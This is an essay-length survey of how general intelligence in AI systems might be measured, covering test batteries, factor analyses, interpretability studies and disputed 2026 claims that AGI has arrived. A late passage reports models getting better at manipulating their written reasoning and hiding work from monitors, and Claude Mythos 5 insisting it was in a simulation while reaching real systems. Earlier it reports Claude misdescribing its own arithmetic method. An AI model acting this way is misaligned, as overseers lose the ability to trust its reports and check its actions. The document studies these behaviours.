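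The equal weights are also questionable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% for speed and zero for storing memories would still earn nine points for its speed, and doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. The total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes, so a strength in one area can offset a zero in another. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root would instead give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total may mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile.

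GPT-5 lost seven points for speed, largely because it was slow with images and sound. Faster chips might have recovered some of those points without any change to the model. The theory includes speed because quick people also tend to do well on other tests. Hernández-Orallo warns that a list of abilities derived from human scores may group unlike things merely because they correlate in people, or may separate similar things because different parts of the brain handle them.

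Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a framework of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They leave out speed, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections, and propose measuring it separately.

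The tests should be private, so that no system has seen the answers, and an independent group should check them. A large sample of adults would take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the profile gives the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms. Several faculties, including attention and learning, do not yet have good tests, so the framework illustrates its profiles with imaginary systems.

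The percentage of people a machine outperforms is easy to understand, but it depends on how much people's scores vary. If nearly every adult recognises 99 or 100 out of 100 household objects, a machine that recognises 97 ranks below almost everyone, though the difference would seldom matter. On a test where people's scores range from 20 to 90, a machine could be ten points below the middle score and still outperform many people. Hernández-Orallo would use such rankings only as a last resort, though he prefers them to comparing a machine with the human average.

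The DeepMind team concedes that a list of human faculties may not suit machines, and expects to revise it. For example, language models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and some machines sense distances with lasers. The framework includes text perception, but requires only that a system understand a text at least as well as a human reader. This is a sensible minimum, but it can't measure any abilities beyond a human reader's that direct access to text makes possible.

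### Factors in the scores of language models

Researchers can also look for structure in machines' scores. Ilić and Gignac analysed the results of 591 language models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history, ethics and common sense. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Both figures are well above those for people.

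Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons for the strong correlations. Machines don't get tired or nervous, and half of the tests were much longer than a person could sit through, so chance had less effect on the scores. The six shortest tests still had an average correlation of 0.63. The tests were also rather alike, and none required spatial reasoning. For some tests, Ilić and Gignac left out questions that didn't fit with the rest, which may also have strengthened the correlations.

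Ilić and Gignac had expected the tests to fall into four groups that psychologists find in people: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. This model did not fit. Besides the general factor, they found only one smaller factor, which combined reading and knowledge. This is some evidence against applying human categories to machines unchanged, though the tests were AI benchmarks that Ilić and Gignac had sorted into these categories themselves.

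Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) had earlier reached an apparently different answer in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which together accounted for 82% of the variation. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting ordinary text). With so few models, the three factors did not fit the data very well, but a second statistical method better suited to small samples gave much the same result.

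The two findings are compatible. Comprehension correlated moderately with both of the other factors, so a general factor could underlie all three. Ilić and Gignac also did not directly test how well a model predicts ordinary text, and a factor can't appear in the results if no test depends on it.

The stronger evidence for separate abilities is that instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests and answering questions, affected them differently. Some of the 29 models had been tuned this way, and they tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text. We would not expect the same training to improve one and harm the other if both depended mainly on a single ability.

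### Size and training as a common cause

Just as differences in health could produce a general factor in mice, differences in size and training could produce one in language models. Larger models trained on more text would tend to do better on every test, even if they solved each one by a separate method.

In the 2023 study, larger models did better on all three factors, most clearly on comprehension. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the numerical values adjusted during training. Parameter count explains only a small part of the correlation between tests. By a rough calculation, comparing only models of the same size would lower the average correlation from 0.73 to about 0.67.

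But the number of parameters is a crude measure of how much a model has learned. Two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text, and the quality of the text matters too. The models also resemble one another because developers use similar data, and many models are modified versions of others. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names, but two models with different names can still derive from the same earlier model.

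A better test would keep the total amount of training the same and vary the training material. If a model trained on law did unusually well at chemistry too, a shared ability would be a good explanation. If developers began to make specialised models for law, chemistry and medicine, the general factor across all models might shrink, even though no existing model had become less general.

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they have not settled whether it reflects intelligence or accumulated learning. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the idea of a hidden trait. They imagine engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo, and who can measure how well a robot plays all three without supposing that it has athletic intelligence. This approach fits the definition of general intelligence as an ability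 to reach many kinds of goal, because that definition leaves open whether the ability comes from one mechanism or many.

### Scales of demand

An average score is a poor guide to which problems a system can solve. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) compares two ways to report a system's performance on mazes: the percentage it solves and the largest maze it can reliably solve. Adding easy mazes to the test raises the percentage but doesn't change the largest size.

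In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) apply the second approach to language models. They wrote 18 scales, each for rating a test item on one kind of demand. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The remaining two measure how unusual an item is and how much work it involves. Level 0 means no demand, and the top level is open-ended.

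In one well-known item, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This item might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in this way, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

The scales can then describe a system as well as an item. Suppose a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and an item demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because it is two levels short on the second ability, and its strength in the third doesn't make up for that. A single average score or a ranking against other systems would not show this mismatch.

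Zhou and colleagues used the item ratings to predict whether each of 15 language models would get a given item right. Their predictions were better than those of methods trained directly on the items' text, especially for tasks and benchmarks that were not in the predictor's training data. This supports the scales more strongly than a neat set of factors would, because a wrong set of scales should predict badly.

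The scale for amount of work deals with a common way of making tests harder, which is to put more items in each exercise. If a system gets 95% of simple additions right, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. An exercise made of ten additions is therefore harder than one addition, but it doesn't require a better grasp of arithmetic.

### Measuring one agent's generality

The general factor and the measurement of an individual's generality answer different questions. The measure from 2021 that separates generality from capability starts with ψ(h), the share of problems an agent solves at difficulty h:

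Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread: S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

Generality: 1 / S

An agent that solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it has zero spread, and therefore infinite generality. Spread grows when an agent fails easy problems but solves some hard ones.

Suppose two agents face problems with difficulties from 0 to 10. The first solves every problem below 4, half of those between 4 and 6, and none above 6. The second solves half of the problems at every difficulty. Each has a capability of 5. For the first agent, the integral in the spread formula is 13, so S = √(26 − 25) = 1 and its generality is 1. For the second, the integral is 25, so S = √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. The second agent solves some very hard problems but is unreliable even on the easiest.

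A trial with the letter series of the C-Test shows how this measure can identify a specialist. Two of the programs relied on arithmetic progressions, in which letters advance by regular steps. They had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people, because they solved some hard series that followed their pattern and failed simple ones that didn't. But a program that could solve every kind of letter series and nothing else would have scored well on generality, because the measure covers only the problems that a tester includes.

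In another trial, 496 people tried a set of mazes. Some of them were very general in this sense, even though the results showed no strong general factor. No single factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variation.

Dhar and colleagues adopt this approach but change the formula. Their version of spread measures how far the difficulties of the problems an agent solves lie from their average, so it is not zero for an agent that solves everything up to some level, and it increases as that level rises. An agent that can solve every problem another agent can, and all the slightly harder ones too, is therefore rated less general. The 2021 formula separates generality from capability better.

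### One number or a profile

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single scale of general intelligence must be arbitrary. A tester would have to list all the kinds of task, give each a weight and combine the results, and equally reasonable ways of doing this might produce very different scores. They doubt, for instance, that seeing the objects in a cluttered room belongs on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. Grasping with five fingers and responding to emotions also take intelligence, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

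This argument is weakest when one system is at least as good as another at everything. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all of the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, so no choice of positive weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The weights do affect the size of the gap, which would be 70 percentage points if only reasoning counted and zero if only memory storage did. The ranking is therefore fairly secure for this list of abilities, but the claim that GPT-5 is about twice as good is not.

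A single overall score also works reasonably well when abilities are strongly correlated. If the models that do better at history nearly always do better at mathematics, most sensible ways of weighting the tests will rank the models in roughly the same order. Ilić and Gignac therefore argue that a reliable general factor would justify an overall score for comparing language models. But Zhou and colleagues warn that factors depend heavily on which systems and tests researchers include, so the justification does not extend to a system outside the population studied.

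Hendrycks and colleagues compare overall intelligence to the horsepower of an engine. Horsepower is a good summary because every engine turns a shaft. A crow, a chess program and a language model have no single job in common, so their ranking depends on which tasks we count. Legg and Hutter's mathematical formula for universal intelligence has the same difficulty, because changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking.

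Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore right about comparisons between very different minds, and those comparisons matter most for recognising an unfamiliar one. A single number is still useful for choosing between two similar language models, but a buyer who needs a system that remembers last month's work should look at the profile, which shows GPT-5's score of zero for that ability.

### Tests made for AI

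In July 2025 a group of researchers argued that we should stop evaluating AI with human tests. Psychologists calibrated those tests to people, and nobody has shown that they measure intelligence in machines. A model's results may also depend on whether it has seen the questions before, and can change when the wording is slightly different. The researchers called for tests designed for AI, either adapted from the methods of psychology or built from scratch.

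One kind of test for machines uses a sandbox, an artificial environment in which developers can train their system however they like. The testers reveal the tasks only after this training and allow no more of it. Hernández-Orallo describes this as a way to encourage systems that master a whole environment. The Animal-AI Olympics, a competition with tasks adapted from experiments on animals, used this format.

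The practical objection is that a score on such a test means little without a human baseline. If a machine scores 80% in a new environment, the tasks may have been trivial or extremely hard. Knowing that most adults score 30% gives us some idea of what the machine has done.

A test can be given to people for reference without becoming a human test, because its tasks can still come from somewhere else and the human score need not be the pass mark. Using human scores for reference works less well when people can't take the test, for instance because it requires reading a million words in a minute. Zhou and colleagues' scales offer another kind of reference, because each level comes with sample items. Readers can see from these what a system at level 4 can do, without knowing how many people could do the same.

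People chose those 18 scales too, partly from human psychology, so they may have missed an ability that only a machine has. The predictions can help reveal such an ability. If a system repeatedly solved items whose demands exceeded its levels, and had not seen those or similar items in training, it would probably be using an ability that none of the scales measures.

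## Evidence from inside AI systems

An ability that no scale measures may still show up in a system's internal workings. Researchers can examine a neural network far more closely than a brain, because they can record every number it computes, change some of them and run the same question again. This can reveal whether the network retrieved a stored answer, like Block's table machine, or worked it out, and whether its procedure is the one people use.

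### Finding a feature and testing it

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, each the activity of one artificial neuron. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku through a substitute network. This network approximately reproduces the neurons' work using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The team labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. If nearly all the texts that activate a feature mention Texas, for example, it is probably a Texas feature.

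To find out whether a labelled feature affects the answer, researchers weaken or strengthen it in the original model and see what changes. The label alone can't show this, because a feature can track something without affecting the answer, just as a speedometer needle tracks a car's speed without controlling it.

Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised this, or it might first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas. When researchers suppressed the features representing Dallas, the Texas features weakened too, and Claude named other state capitals. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar question about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". So Claude does use Texas as an intermediate step. It also uses a shortcut alongside this reasoning, so a single answer can be partly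 memorised and partly worked out.

Interventions can also reveal a strategy that we would not expect from the training goal. In about half of the poems that Lindsey and colleagues examined, features for possible rhyming words were active in Claude before the line began, although a system trained to predict one word at a time might be expected to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When the team inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" before the line began in 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

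### Addition on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole procedure that a much smaller network used to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. Four hours after 10 is 2 on an ordinary clock because the count restarts after 12. In the same way, 100 + 50 = 37 on the 113-hour clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

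The network treats each number as an angle and adds two numbers by combining the angles. It represents an angle by its sine and cosine, so it can use identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is roughly:

score(c) = Σ<sub>k</sub> cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here *k* is the number of times the hand goes round the circle as the numbers run from 0 to 112. The network uses five values of *k*. For the right answer, each of the five terms is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. One value of *k* would not be enough, because a wrong answer can land in almost the same place on the circle. The table shows what happens to an answer that is 8 too high, if all five terms have equal weight:

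| k | Right answer | Answer 8 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The two answers are nearly tied with *k* = 14 alone. At *k* = 35, the wrong answer is almost on the opposite side of the circle, so the right answer has a clearly higher total.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by showing that removing any of the five components made the network's errors much worse, while removing everything else slightly improved its results. Nobody adds like this in daily life, but anyone who knows trigonometry can check that the procedure is correct. It is real addition by Millière and Rathkopf's standard, though only for the 113 numbers the network accepts as input.

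The network eventually got nearly all the pairs it had not been trained on right, so its scores already showed that it had not just memorised sums. The scores did not show how it solved new pairs or when it learned to solve them. The network memorised answers for about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, then formed the trigonometric procedure over the next 8,000 passes, while its performance on new pairs stayed poor. Performance improved suddenly only when training removed the memorised answers. A tester who stopped at pass 9,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples, although most of the general procedure was already in place.

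Other networks have learned similar procedures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. But the task does not fully determine the mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for the same sums.

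### Claude's account of its own arithmetic

According to Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates that something near 36 plus something near 60 is somewhere near 92. The other uses only the last digits and applies a learned rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. People also know the sums of single digits by heart, but at school they learn to use them one column at a time.

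When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the internal record showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Claude learned to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do arithmetic by a separate process, so its description may not match the method it uses.

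Claude's explanation also left out how widely it uses the last-digit path. The feature for 6 and 9 is active in astronomical tables and lists of references as well as in sums. In one reference to the journal *Polymer*, it helped Claude predict that volume 36 appeared in 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence of a general procedure, because Claude first had to recognise that the reference called for addition.

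Tests that rely on self-report therefore need some other check. When Beger and colleagues asked models to state the rule behind an answer to a ConceptARC puzzle, they could at least compare the stated rule with the grid the model produced. We can't check Claude's description of its method against its answer, because the method it describes and the method it uses both give 95.

An inaccurate self-report does not show a lack of intelligence. Clever Hans's questioners, for example, did not notice that their own head movements were cueing the horse. But models learn to describe themselves from text written by people, so their self-reports will probably make them seem more like us than they are.

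### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can learn something unfamiliar that researchers find inside a machine. It used AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may use ideas that chess players have missed.

Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The team recorded the network's activity along the continuation AlphaZero preferred and along some it rejected. They then looked for simple patterns in the activity that were consistently stronger along the preferred continuation, or consistently weaker if the plan was to avoid something, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to find ideas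 it had learned late in its training.

They next tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not learned it, using positions that illustrated the concept. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The team then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe them better than patterns from human games.

In a position illustrating one of the remaining concepts, most players would capture on the side of the board where the black king is exposed and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

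Four top grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, took part. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. Between the first and last stages, the share of puzzles they got right rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

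The percentages imply small numbers, with the four players together going from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the player who gained least solving just one more puzzle than before. An answer counted as "correct" if it matched what AlphaZero would have played. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions, so some of the gain may come from easier puzzles or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), says more cautiously that the results "suggest" an improvement.

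Teaching apparently failed for one concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material, often with a less protected king than a person would accept. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the teaching, but missed AlphaZero's move in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues think the concept may be inherently difficult or may require more examples to learn.

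The study still makes it likely that people can learn some unfamiliar ideas from examples, even if nobody can put them neatly into words. We can't infer from it what share of a machine's ideas people could learn, because the team had already discarded every idea that another copy of the machine failed to learn. The grandmasters also already understood concepts such as space and king safety, and mostly had to learn when to give each one priority.

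### Do models come to represent the world alike?

Machine concepts may be less foreign than we fear if different systems tend to arrive at the same ones, much as ravens and apes evolved similar abilities separately. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things; on this hypothesis, pictures and text are like different shadows of the same world.

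Huh and colleagues compared models by checking which items each model represents as similar. For example, if seven of the ten photographs closest to a beach photograph in one model are also among the ten closest in another, the overlap for that photograph is 70%. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks overlapped more with one another. Models trained only on text also overlapped with models trained only on images when the text models processed captions of the pictures that the vision models processed. Better language models tended to overlap more.

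Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general models have fewer options. If that is right, general intelligence itself would push different minds towards similar representations. They also point out that this similarity is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for instance, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

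Later researchers disagree about how much converges. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) suspected that some of the similarity was an artefact, because larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they estimated this effect by shuffling the data and corrected for it. After the correction, larger models were still more alike in which items they placed near each other, but the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared, much as two sketch maps can show the same towns as neighbours but at different distances.

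The correction may be too strong. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying it to the highest score among many layers can remove the overall trend. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, on one standard measure, language models scored 0.864 for similarity before training and 0.612 after it. Some of the similarity therefore comes from their common design. The trained models were most alike in how they took in a problem, and this agreement was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Gröger and colleagues found this measure unreliable, so the exact figures may not mean much. But models can clearly represent a question in similar ways without answering it in similar ways.

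*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity alone can't show that two models represent the same thing, and recommends studying what a representation does within the whole system. Interventions are one way to do this.

Even strong convergence among today's models would be limited evidence about minds in general. People took most of the photographs and wrote the captions that these models learned from, so the data reflects what people noticed and thought worth recording. A better test would use systems that had learned from something else, such as what an octopus tastes through its suckers.

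### Concepts without a human counterpart

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that two models might also converge on a concept that no person has. They distinguish several ways in which a machine can be alien. It may have an unfamiliar origin and abilities that exceed ours, or goals that differ from ours but we can still describe. It may also have ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they hear them, as seems to be true of many of AlphaZero's. Pierucci and colleagues are interested in the stronger possibility that a model represents and uses distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept.

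They support this with a counting argument. Every description is a finite string of symbols, and we could in principle put them all in one endless list. If a network's activity can vary continuously, it has infinitely many possible states, and any set of those states is a possible distinction. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no list can include all these sets, so some distinctions have no description in any language.

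Real computers have only finitely many states, so the argument has to be about the length of descriptions. A network of ten on-or-off units has 1,024 states, and the number of possible sets of these states has 309 digits. We could describe each set by listing its members, but hardly any have a short description.

The same is true of a brain, or of ten light switches. Almost all these distinctions are arbitrary, like most of LeCun's ways of sorting visual patterns, and nothing uses them. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say that only experiments can show whether trained models use any distinctions we lack. The argument therefore shows only that models have the capacity to represent such concepts.

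Pierucci and colleagues propose a way to look for a feature inside a model that matches no human concept. Researchers would first find a pattern that recurs reliably and show by intervention that it changes what the model does. Only then would they ask what it means. For example, a single feature might respond to a deceptive promise, a surprising chord, an exception to a legal rule and a late branch in a computer program. "Broken expectation" roughly fits all four, but the feature might track something more exact that we have no concept for. These examples are hypothetical, and Pierucci and colleagues have not found such a feature.

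Proving that a feature has no human counterpart would be hard, because researchers who can't interpret it now may be able to later. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things look meaningless until researchers separate them into features. The five components of the clock-face network would also have looked strange to anyone who had not thought of trigonometry. To make a convincing case, researchers would have to show that many people had tried to learn the concept from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's, and had failed.

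OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed", because it results from repeating a simple optimisation step many times with immense computing power. Researchers can discover small mechanisms inside it, as neuroscientists do in brains, but cannot fully describe how the whole system works. Pachocki says that the resulting intelligence is not directly comparable with ours, and need not match all our abilities to become very useful or very dangerous. As it overtakes people in more respects, its capabilities also become harder to judge. We also cannot assume that it will generalise from human principles as a person would.

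None of this requires concepts beyond human understanding. Pachocki's more specific evidence is about self-report. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that its models write out before they answer, but its tests indicate that this is becoming less dependable, because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Pierucci and colleagues describe a case at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while reaching real computer systems. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop it, and Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone.

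### Searching with human concepts

So far, researchers looking inside models have mostly found concepts that people already had. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues found that they could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. This is some of the best evidence that a machine can arrive at human concepts without copying people, because AlphaZero shared only the rules of chess with human players.

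Searching a network for a human chess concept such as king safety can detect that concept but not an unfamiliar one. A network could represent the world in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar ones. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of extraterrestrials in such a large universe. The reason may be that models learn mostly from human writing, or that most methods start with a concept that a person has chosen.

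Methods that start from the machine's own activity reduce this bias but don't remove it. Schut and colleagues did not tell their program what to look for, but they kept only what another network could learn. Lindsey and colleagues let the features emerge from the model, but then chose labels and examples that made sense to them. They report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even then traced only a small part of what the model did. If Claude has a procedure unlike any human procedure, it could easily be in the part they couldn't explain.

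## The record of AI systems in use and the claims that general intelligence has arrived

### Judging machines as we judge people

We judge people's intelligence by what they say and do, without examining their neurons. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that we should judge machines in the same way. They concluded that the best language models were already generally intelligent.

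They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They assume that people have it. Since nobody knows everything or can do every job, it can't require perfection or universal mastery. They add that it doesn't require working the way humans do, or having abilities beyond ours. No sharp line separates having it from lacking it, so no single test can be decisive, and we have to let the evidence build up.

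Chen and colleagues weigh three tiers of evidence for general intelligence, according to Johnson's article for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier includes gold medals at olympiads, solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had met the lower two, and pointed out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

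We need less evidence of general intelligence from a person than from a machine because we already know so much about people. Someone who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly read a bus timetable, but we would have to check whether a machine that did as well could read one. This supports Tim Maudlin's point that a system's origins count as evidence. Maudlin goes further in the comments at Daily Nous. Asked by another commenter whether any performance could persuade him that a system very unlike a person was intelligent, he answered that output alone never could, because intelligent behaviour has to come about in a way appropriately similar to ours. That requirement would also exclude Block's imagined Martians, who plainly think, though by very different methods. Maudlin is right about origins, but he gives no good reason to require a human-like process.

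Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric when critics demand a human ability that models lack, such as controlling a body. The objection holds against their definition, though not necessarily against their conclusion. They could define general intelligence without mentioning humans, but they would then have to show that models succeed in enough kinds of environment, and conversation and exam problems cover only a few.

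Will Conner complains that Chen and colleagues dismiss autonomy too quickly. He finds it plausible that a general intelligence must transfer its knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues grant that models normally act only when a user starts them, but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Conner would expect more argument from a student, and he is right, because the oracle is an example of wisdom but not obviously of general intelligence. But his criticism doesn't show that models lack general intelligence, because we can test whether a system transfers knowledge and adapts its plans even if a person chose its goal.

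In another exchange, about learning, Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays as well as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi objects that a child learns a language from far less data than a model does. They are talking about different things, because the two masters have the same skill but the faster learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

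In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a long version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that good scores on standard tests are poor evidence of flexibility in the real world. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. This difference would matter in any unfamiliar setting where evidence is thin. They also say that models depend on people to set tasks, judge results and correct mistakes, a claim we can check against the events of later 2026.

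The blog post *Turing cycles* questions whether there is a definite answer to whether general intelligence has arrived. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so it has arrived in one sense and not in another. That is a good reason to ask which abilities a system has shown and in what settings.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that it had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. That Sunday Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of the company that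 built the data centre. Huang's commercial interest makes his claim weak evidence, though it could still be true.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'* that Huang had also said in March that AGI had been achieved. According to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw at the time. If AGI existed in March, it can't have arrived in September, unless Huang meant something different by "AGI" each time.

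Other people put the date much earlier, or in the future, in large part because they apply different standards. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks that the first large language models were already general, even though they could barely put a sentence together. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that these models would one day be seen as the first true AGI, as we now regard the slow and unreliable ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than people do, and that today's models do not qualify.

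The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age he was sure that Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right. Such a failure would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but not the more modest claim that it is generally intelligent, since people also fail at things that other minds find trivial.

### Tests that nobody has run

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, which publishes a journal and runs a conference on AGI, therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench.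 For the imitation game, the society gives no result for Astra and instead cites evidence from earlier GPT models. It says Astra has not been directly evaluated on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

A missing result is different from a failure. A system that fails a test lacks either the ability being tested or something else the test demands, but we learn nothing from a test it hasn't taken. Suppose a system has passed five of ten tests, failed one and never taken the other four. Its score is 5 out of 10 if we count the missing tests as failures, and 5 out of 6 if we leave them out. If it took all ten, its score could be anywhere from 5 to 9.

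The missing tests are also unlikely to be a random sample. Testers prefer tasks that a system can do through text and a screen, and companies have little reason to publish bad results. The society's list includes the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra would fail this test because it has no hands, even if it could work out where a stranger keeps the coffee filters. A tester could check for that ability by having a person follow Astra's instructions.

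GPT-4.5, a related system, passed the Turing test with one set of instructions but did badly without them, so we can't be sure that Astra would pass under the same conditions. A proposal by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage avoids some of the vagueness in the September claims. They named ten very different tasks and said beforehand that success in at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

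### The mathematical record

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence from outside standard tests. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me". He admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts of the argument.

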